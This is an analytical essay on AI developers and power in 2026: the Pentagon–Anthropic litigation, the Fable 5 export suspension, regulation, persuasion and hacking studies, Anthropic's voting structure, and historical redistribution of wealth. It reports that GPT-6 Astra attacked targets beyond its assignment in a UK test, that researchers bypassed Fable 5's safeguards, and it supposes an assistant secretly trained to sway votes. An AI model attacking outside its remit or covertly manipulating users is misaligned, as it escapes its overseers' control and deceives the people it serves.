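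On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep possible saboteurs out of its most sensitive computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

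Anthropic still refused. The dispute then went through two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. The dates come from Lin's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* and Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

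| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, provisionally blocks the measures before her |
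| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

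The courts disagreed partly because Lin looked at Anthropic's control over deployed models, while the Washington majority looked at what the company builds into models during training. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its contractual restrictions on the Pentagon's use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes one of the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Both views can be right, because Anthropic trains the model that replaces the one it can't alter.

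In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that an army can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. A general who discovers mid-battle that a system won't do something has a real problem, even if the supplier had good reasons for the restriction.

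As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but there is no government-wide ban. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers.

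The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic drop the two restrictions, and Anthropic couldn't keep them without losing its military business. Anthropic also couldn't stop the armed forces from using AI, because Hegseth had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms mean what OpenAI says, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei told his staff at the time that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

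Anthropic's capability did give it some protection. Officials kept talking to the company about Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, even as government lawyers called the company a security risk, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April. Unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by December, vetted US public-sector cybersecurity teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud. But Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

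The courts protected the company more. Hegseth's February directive barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, and they supply Anthropic's computing power. Enforcing the directive literally could have cut off the chips that Claude runs on, even though Anthropic had the most capable models in some fields. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

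### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June the government used a different law, and Anthropic obeyed at once. The company released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later it received an export control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces to the Department of Commerce. The directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

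Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the episode a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. This account comes from an interested party. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't weigh the government's reasons against the company's.

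Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after they lost it. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help them.

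A letter from the government was enough to make Anthropic give way almost completely. The government didn't have to use force or prove its case in court, because the company's staff, bank accounts and most of its business partners are within reach of American law. This is strong evidence that the developer of a leading model cannot yet ignore its own government.

The episode gives less support to the hope that institutions keep power divided. Customers in Germany or India also lost the model, on the orders of a government they can't vote out. Washington's control over Anthropic, which had the most capable model, gave it power over foreigners that it wouldn't have had if they could get an equally good model elsewhere. The power that came from Anthropic's capability belonged largely to the US government.

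### Slower forms of control

Other authorities have powers over developers that take longer to use. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from their developers, test the models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

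The fine is a weak threat to the largest developers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts Anthropic's sales for the first half of 2026 at $16 billion. At that rate, annual sales would be $32 billion and the maximum fine about $1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Exclusion from a market of 450 million people would hurt a developer more, but Europeans would also lose access to its model. The Commission's threat to exclude a developer is therefore most credible when another developer sells a model that is nearly as good.

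The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation can make companies hand over documents, but it has not yet forced any of them to change a product.

The states have moved faster than Congress. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI told California's governor in October that it would support annual independent audits and a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". The following month, the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI may have conceded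 this because it expected California to act anyway, but a company can also support a rule because it hopes to help write it or because smaller competitors will find it harder to meet.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". If anyone gave way, it was the government, which accepted promises when it could have asked Congress for a law.

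The same government shut down a model within hours in June and asked for voluntary promises in September. So the accord's weakness shows that the state chose not to use its power over developers, not that it lacked any. Developers may have influenced that choice, and if they can persuade a government not to regulate them, they don't need to defy it.

### Tests of persuasion and hacking

Capability might also give its holder direct influence over people, without any government's permission. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds when they have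 not, but few will donate money just to be polite.

Hackenburg and colleagues had already measured such effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. About 40% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, more than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the person did. The more persuasive models also made more false claims.

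These results don't fit well with the idea that whoever controls the best model gains the most power. If special training matters more than size, a party or a foreign government could train a cheap open-weight model to persuade nearly as well as frontier models. But it would lack an audience. The participants in these studies had agreed to talk, usually for pay, whereas most voters will not sit through a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

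Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and talking to a chatbot about an election changes the votes of 5% of the people who do it. A campaign that gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot changes 10,000 votes. If 60% of voters already use one company's assistant, and the company secretly trains it to favour a candidate, it could change 300,000. The company has 30 times as much power over the vote as the campaign, with the same capability, because it already has the users. Most of that power would disappear if people found out and switched to another assistant, or if rival assistants favoured other candidates.

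Cybersecurity tests have a similar limitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own is growing rapidly. But the testers choose the target, supply the computing power and prevent interference, while a real attacker faces defenders who notice and police or armies who may respond.

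Organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme confirmed at least 129,000 software flaws in real systems between April and July, according to unwire.hk. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used an early version of Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would once have taken a larger team several months. The organisations reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

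Repairs still depend on people. If each flaw took one engineer a day to fix, 129,000 flaws would keep nearly 600 engineers busy for a year. Anthropic expects checking and repair to become the bottleneck, and has advised technology managers to set aside more staff. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because one unrepaired flaw may be enough to get in. Hacking could therefore turn capability into power with relatively few helpers, at least until defenders catch up.

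The systems may also disobey, as happened at Hugging Face. In September the UK institute found that an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment during a simulation, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

### Who controls a developer

If a developer gains power, the people who control the company will decide how that power is used, and they may not be the people who own most of it. Anthropic is the best documented example because it had to describe how it is controlled before it sold shares to the public on 19 November. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest sum ever raised in a stock market listing.

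According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can outvote all public shareholders combined. The founders' own shares, including some options, were worth about $141 billion at the listing price, or roughly 9% of the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that their voting power would stay the same even if that stake shrank.

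| Who | What they control | Share in profits from this class |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Election and removal of most directors | None |
| Other employees (Class E) | Votes on a few matters | None |
| Business partners (Class N) | Almost no votes | Yes |

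The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it could replace most of the board, which could then dismiss him. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so he expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the structure protects the company from investors who might push it to put profit ahead of its mission. It also protects the founders from investors who think they have abandoned the mission.

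Owning shares therefore gives an investor very little control. Someone who spent $150 billion on a tenth of the company's shares would get about 5% of the general votes and would still lose to four founders. A household with $1.2 million in shares would have no realistic way to win a vote. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that other technology founders have made similar arrangements. Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of its stock.

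Investors can still influence a company by refusing to give it more money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, six times what it has on hand. It has to keep earning or borrowing the difference, so large customers, lenders and cloud companies may have more influence than shareholders with votes. But lenders and cloud companies have influence because the developer needs what they provide, and a very profitable developer would need them less.

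Formal control can also fail when employees object. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The employees could not overrule the board, but the company would have been worth little without them. If AI systems come to do most of a developer's research, employees will lose this leverage, and whoever holds the formal votes will have more power than they do now.

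### Evidence that would separate the views

In 2026 developers argued with their government, sued it and refused its contracts, but they obeyed its direct orders. The government bullied a developer and lost in one court, then won in another. These disputes can't settle whether capability becomes power, because people who expect it to can reply that the systems were not yet capable enough to produce a different outcome.

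A developer openly overruling its own government would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the government issues another directive like the one in June, and the company keeps its model running. If police, courts and chip suppliers then fail to stop it, or don't dare to try, its capability has outweighed legal authority and physical force. Refusing to sign a contract doesn't count, because any supplier may do that. A lawsuit doesn't count either, because a company that sues is asking the state to decide.

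A government could also take over a developer's systems for its rulers' own use, such as spying on opponents or staying in office after losing an election. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in that direction, since the order would have forced a company to supply AI without the restriction on surveillance. But he didn't carry out the threat, and a court could have reviewed the order if he had. In many wars, democracies have compelled companies to supply their armies under laws that judges can review and legislatures can repeal. Such compulsion would support the pessimists only if the rulers kept using the systems after a court or legislature had told them to stop.

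## Whether spreading money or assets has spread power

A government that can make a company supply its army can also make the company's owners share what they earn. Governments have redistributed income, land and company shares many times, and most recipients have lived better as a result. Whether recipients also gained a say in how their country or workplace was run has depended less on how much they received than on who enforced the transfer and whether they could vote.

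| Case | What people received | Who enforced it | Did they live better? | Did they gain a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf monarchies | Income and services | Ruling families | Yes | Very little |
| Alaska and Norway | Income, services | Elected governments | Yes | They already had one |
| Japan, 1946–50 | Land | American occupation | Yes | Yes, because they could also vote |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Land | Authoritarian governments with American backing | Yes | Not for almost 40 years |
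| Russia, 1992–94 | Shares they could sell | The state, briefly | Hardly | No |
| Sweden, 1984–91 | Some control over companies | Elected government | No clear change | A little, then they lost it |

### Income without a vote

The citizens of Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the closest existing example of people supported by an economy that doesn't need most of their labour. They pay no tax on their wages and receive free healthcare and schooling, cheap fuel, help with housing and, in many cases, a well-paid government job. In Qatar and the Emirates, foreigners outnumber citizens by about eight or nine to one and do nearly all the private-sector work.

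All four countries are monarchies whose rulers appoint the government. Kuwait went furthest in sharing power, with an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, and most state benefits depend on citizenship.

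Gulf rulers have paid more when they felt threatened, as the commitment problem predicts. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits, and his interior ministry banned demonstrations. Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before a planned protest. People protested anyway, and a month later Saudi troops arrived to support the government. In 2020, after the threat had passed and oil prices had fallen, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance, with no elected parliament to object.

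Most people in the Gulf had little political power before oil, so they had little to lose. Kuwait's merchants were an exception. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the ruler once depended on the merchants' money, and how in 1938 they made him accept an elected council, which lasted some months. Once he had oil revenue, he no longer needed them. The merchants withdrew from politics, and the ruling family left them a very profitable trade. They grew richer but lost influence, and pessimists expect the same to happen to everyone else if wealth is redistributed after automation.

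### Payments from a government that voters can remove

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create a fund for part of its oil revenue. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The fund now holds $86 billion, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). The economist Matthew Berman estimated in 2018 that the dividend lowered the poverty rate among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to 22%.

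Alaskans have also used their votes to defend the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no. But when oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature sets the payment each year, regardless of the formula in the law. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and voters chose a candidate who promised full dividends. The legislature has still paid less than the old formula every year since. Alaskans could punish the governor who cut their payment, but they couldn't make the state restore it, partly because many of them also wanted money for schools and no income tax.

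Norway mostly spends its oil money on public services. Trammell and Ho class this as close to universal basic services, in which the state provides what people need instead of the cash to buy it. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* puts the country's fund at $2.3 trillion, or about $410,000 per Norwegian. Under its spending rule, the government should use only about 3% of the fund in a normal year, or roughly $12,000 per person.

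The fund is also one of the world's largest shareholders, but it caps its stake in any company at 10%, as TAG24 notes in *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, and it usually owns far less. In November 2025 the fund, which owned about 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes were in favor.

Neither fund created the political rights that protect it. Norway had universal suffrage for over 50 years before prospectors found oil in 1969. These two cases show that a democracy can share out a large income without ruining itself, but they can't show that sharing income makes a country democratic.

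### What oil does to democracy

Political scientists have tested the wider pattern and disagree about it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and related the score to its oil exports five years earlier, allowing for its income, Muslim population and previous score. A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of the oil alone.

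He found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money tax people less and spend more on them, so people demand less in return. The second is that these governments can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil makes a country richer without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that oil countries differ from others in ways such a comparison can miss. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when drillers struck oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo collected data on 168 countries from as far back as 1800 and tested whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on oil and minerals. They also compared political change in these resource-reliant countries with change in neighbours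 that had no such resources. They found no tendency towards autocracy, and in many of their tests resources were associated with more democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect on democracy changed during the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, they found that oil hindered democracy from about 1980 onwards.

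If Haber and Menaldo are right, an established democracy that comes to depend on AI income will probably remain a democracy. But very few countries in either dataset had both a huge resource income and a population that nobody needed to employ. Norwegians, for example, still work and pay tax on their wages. AI income would grow as wages disappeared, so the history of oil outside the Gulf is no test of that part of the intelligence curse.

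Andersen and Ross's result suggests that the danger comes when the ruler controls the income, which is a reason for caution about public wealth funds. Most AI profits now go to private companies. A state fund would share them more widely, but it would also give whoever governs a large income that taxpayers can't withhold.

Venezuela's elected government gave more money to the poor while concentrating its own power. The country had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. After employees of the state oil company went on strike in late 2002, he dismissed about 18,000 of them, took firm control of the company's revenue and spent heavily on the poor. Poverty fell sharply while oil prices were high, but in the same years Chávez and his allies filled the courts and the electoral authority with supporters.

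### Land for tenants

Land gives its owner an income and some independence, so transferring land should spread more power than paying cash. Three East Asian governments moved farmland from landlords to tenants within a few years of the Second World War. The figures are approximate, and the fall in the tenants' share shows roughly how much of the land changed owners.

| | Farmland worked by tenants before | After | Political system that followed |
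|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–50 | 46% | 10% | Competitive elections |
| South Korea, 1948–51 | 65% | 8% | Mostly authoritarian until 1987 |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | 40% | 15% | Martial law until 1987 |

Outsiders made each reform possible. In Japan the American occupation ordered the reform, and landlords had no army or parliament to turn to. The state bought all the land of absentee landlords, and most of what resident landlords rented out, at prices that inflation soon made negligible. Village commissions decided which plots to transfer, and each had five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who already owned the land they worked.

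In South Korea, the American military government first sold farms that had belonged to Japanese owners. The new South Korean government then had to compete with the North, which had given land away in 1946. Many landlords sold early because they expected a land reform law, and inflation during the Korean War wiped out most of the value of what the state owed the others.

Taiwan's rulers were outsiders who had fled from mainland China, owned little land on the island, and had killed many of its leading citizens while crushing an uprising in 1947. They paid landlords for their land partly in shares of four state companies. A few families used these shares to move into industry, including the Koo family, which came to control Taiwan Cement, but most former landlords did not.

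All three reforms broke the landlords' hold on the countryside and raised tenants' incomes. The new owners' political influence depended on whether they could vote the government out. Japanese farmers became a core constituency of the Liberal Democratic Party, which kept rice prices high and foreign rice out for decades. Taiwanese farmers had no such vote, and until the early 1970s their government made them trade rice for fertiliser on poor terms. Some political scientists think equal landholding made democracy easier in both South Korea and Taiwan, though it came almost 40 years after the reforms.

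Michael Albertus found a similar pattern in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015). Autocrats carried out most of Latin America's large land reforms, often to destroy landowners who might have challenged them. Confiscating an elite's assets weakens it, but the power goes first to whoever confiscates them. If the US government took half of every AI company, the public would control that stake only to the extent that it controls the government.

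### Shares that people could sell

Russia tried something close to universal basic capital. From October 1992 each of its 148 million citizens could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, so many sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Factory managers bought shares from their workers or pressed them to vote as management wished. In 1995 the government, short of money, auctioned stakes in some of the largest companies to a few bankers. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, and eight years later the company was worth tens of billions.

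This supports the proposal by Growiec and colleagues to bar people from selling the capital they receive. But a ban would not have given Russian workers control. Even where employees held most of a company's shares, they were scattered and afraid for their jobs, and the manager ran the factory much as before.

Employee share schemes in richer countries have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The blog Tax Research UK, whose author used to set up such schemes, argues that they can even reduce workers' influence, because managers can tell "owners" that a pay claim would hurt their own business. A reader replies that his wife has made £17,400 after tax in eight years from her employer's scheme. Both can be right, because a scheme can make workers money without giving them more control.

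### Sweden's attempt to move control

In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed a way to give workers control of large companies. Every year, each company would issue new shares worth 20% of its profits and give them to union-run funds. Workers would not receive the shares individually and nobody could sell them, so the funds' holdings could only grow.

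Suppose a company earns a profit of 10% of its value each year and issues new shares worth a fifth of that profit, or 2% of its value. The old owners' stake shrinks by a factor of 1.02 each year, so after 35 years they hold half of the company. If the profit is 20%, they lose their majority in 18 years.

The union confederation adopted the plan in 1976. Its allies, the Social Democrats, lost the election that autumn after 44 years in government, and the plan was one of several reasons. Business owners campaigned against the plan for years. On 4 October 1983, some 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm, in one of the largest demonstrations Sweden had seen.

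The Social Democrats were back in power by then and passed a much weaker version in December. Five regional funds would buy shares on the open market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and each could hold at most 8% of the votes in a company. The funds would stop receiving new money in 1990. They ended up owning only a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government abolished them after the 1991 election and used much of the money to endow research foundations.

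Swedish unions were among the strongest in the world, with about four in five workers as members, and had a friendly government for most of this period. They still couldn't take control of companies from owners who had years of warning, whereas Japanese landlords lost more in four years under an occupying army. In Sweden, nobody suppressed the business owners or their opponents. The wage-earner funds lost because most voters didn't want them, so their defeat also shows that voters already had the power to decide who should own industry.

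### How much policy wealth buys

If rich people can use money to get the policies they want, spreading wealth should spread political influence too. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US national policy. They estimated support for each proposal among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

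Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four in five supported. After they controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a change.

Other researchers dispute how much this proves. The two income groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which the same method made average citizens look far weaker than they were. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) counted only the 185 proposals on which most of the rich and most of the middle took opposite sides. The rich got their way on 53% of these (about 98) and the middle on 47% (about 87), a gap that chance could easily produce.

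Gilens and Page answered that counting majorities throws away most of the information in the surveys. Their study may also understate the power of the very rich, because people at the 90th percentile are well-paid professionals and a survey of ordinary size reaches almost no billionaires. Since then, money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the political debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and is backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that wants more regulation.

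If wealth strongly influences policy, concentrated AI fortunes are more dangerous and spreading them would do more good. If it has little influence, votes protect people more than owning shares would, and the question is whether votes will still protect them once nobody needs their work.

### When rulers strip the rich

Very rich people have also lost to governments that had police and soldiers. By 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and was funding opposition parties. Armed officers arrested him on his plane that October. The government billed his oil company, Yukos, more than $25 billion in taxes and auctioned its main oilfields, which the state company Rosneft soon acquired. He spent ten years in prison. In 2014 international arbitrators ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former shareholders $50 billion. The Dutch courts finally upheld the award in 2025, but Russia still hasn't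 paid.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai in October 2020. Ten days later they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%, though he still had a fortune of many billions of dollars.

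Both men had enormous wealth but depended on a state that could arrest them, so money was not the strongest form of power in either country. These cases count against the idea that power simply follows ownership. They offer the public little reassurance, because the rulers kept the power for themselves. Neither man's company made anything that could have stopped the police. An AI developer that could defend itself by force would be in a different position from Yukos, though the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that no developer could do so by mid-2026.

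Democracies can also reduce an owner's control without taking his money. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in each of the new companies. The shares rose in price, and he became richer.

### What governments and companies had offered by December 2026

The main US proposals would spread money or shares, and only one bill would give a public body control over AI companies.

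| Scheme | Sum | Legal force | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law | Investments they can use from age 18, no direct votes |
| Sanders's wealth fund bill | About $7 trillion of shares | A bill that almost certainly won't pass | Over $1,000 a year in cash, while a commission votes |
| OpenAI's wealth fund offer | 1–5% of the company | Reported proposal | Returns on the shares, with terms unsettled |
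| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $75 billion | Company commitment that needs stockholder approval | Grants or cash, no votes |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their shares, about $113 billion | Pledge | Gifts, no votes |
| Musk's SpaceX offer | One share per child, about $10.7 billion | Promise on social media | A share each, with terms unknown |

Trump Accounts are the only scheme in the table that is already law. In October 2026 the Treasury automatically enrolled millions of children, according to CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share*, though only those born in the four eligible years get the government's $1,000. If it grows by 7% a year, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. The money goes into funds that track American share indexes, and the fund managers cast the votes. President Trump has talked of a parallel scheme for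 adults, and an investor who promoted the accounts wants to open them to everyone under 40, according to a news report reposted by alchristie, in *Expansion of Trump Accounts!*

The US government has also taken direct stakes in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which left it with hardly any control. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president veto plant closures and some other decisions. Neither deal gave citizens a payment or a vote. According to TAG24, the White House is split over what to do with any shares in AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants them to go into Trump Accounts, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

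Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan in June. His bill would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to give half their stock to a public fund. If the fund held $7 trillion in stock, a 5% dividend would pay $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each American. The government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board, PYMNTS reported in *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could block company decisions it thought would harm the public, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

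Sanders's bill would therefore shift a great deal of control to the commission rather than to the public. If it had been in force in 2026, the president who ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products would have nominated the people who held half of Anthropic's stock. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that Russia's government is draining its national wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine. The Gulf is a closer comparison. Qatar's state fund bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, and an Abu Dhabi state investment company has put money into OpenAI. The citizens of both places already own part of these companies through their rulers, but they have no say in what the rulers do with those stakes.

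AI companies have offered much smaller stakes. OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government 1% to 5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). A 5% stake would amount to a one-time sum of about $150 per American for every $1 trillion of OpenAI's value. Senator Elizabeth Warren would prefer a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

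Anthropic announced its own fund in October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the company's stock market listing valuation, 5% is worth about $75 billion. If Anthropic measures each 50% rise from the previous one, its value would have to grow more than sevenfold before the fund could reach 15% of the company.

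The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers displaced by AI, though those workers would have no right to its help. It can't use its shares for lobbying or political gifts, but it is a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that the AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries of such plans.

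Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Their pledge, the fund and a programme that matches employees' donations together set aside roughly 20% of the company for public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If the founders keep the pledge, it will be one of the largest gifts in history, but they will still control the company because their voting majority doesn't depend on how much of it they own.

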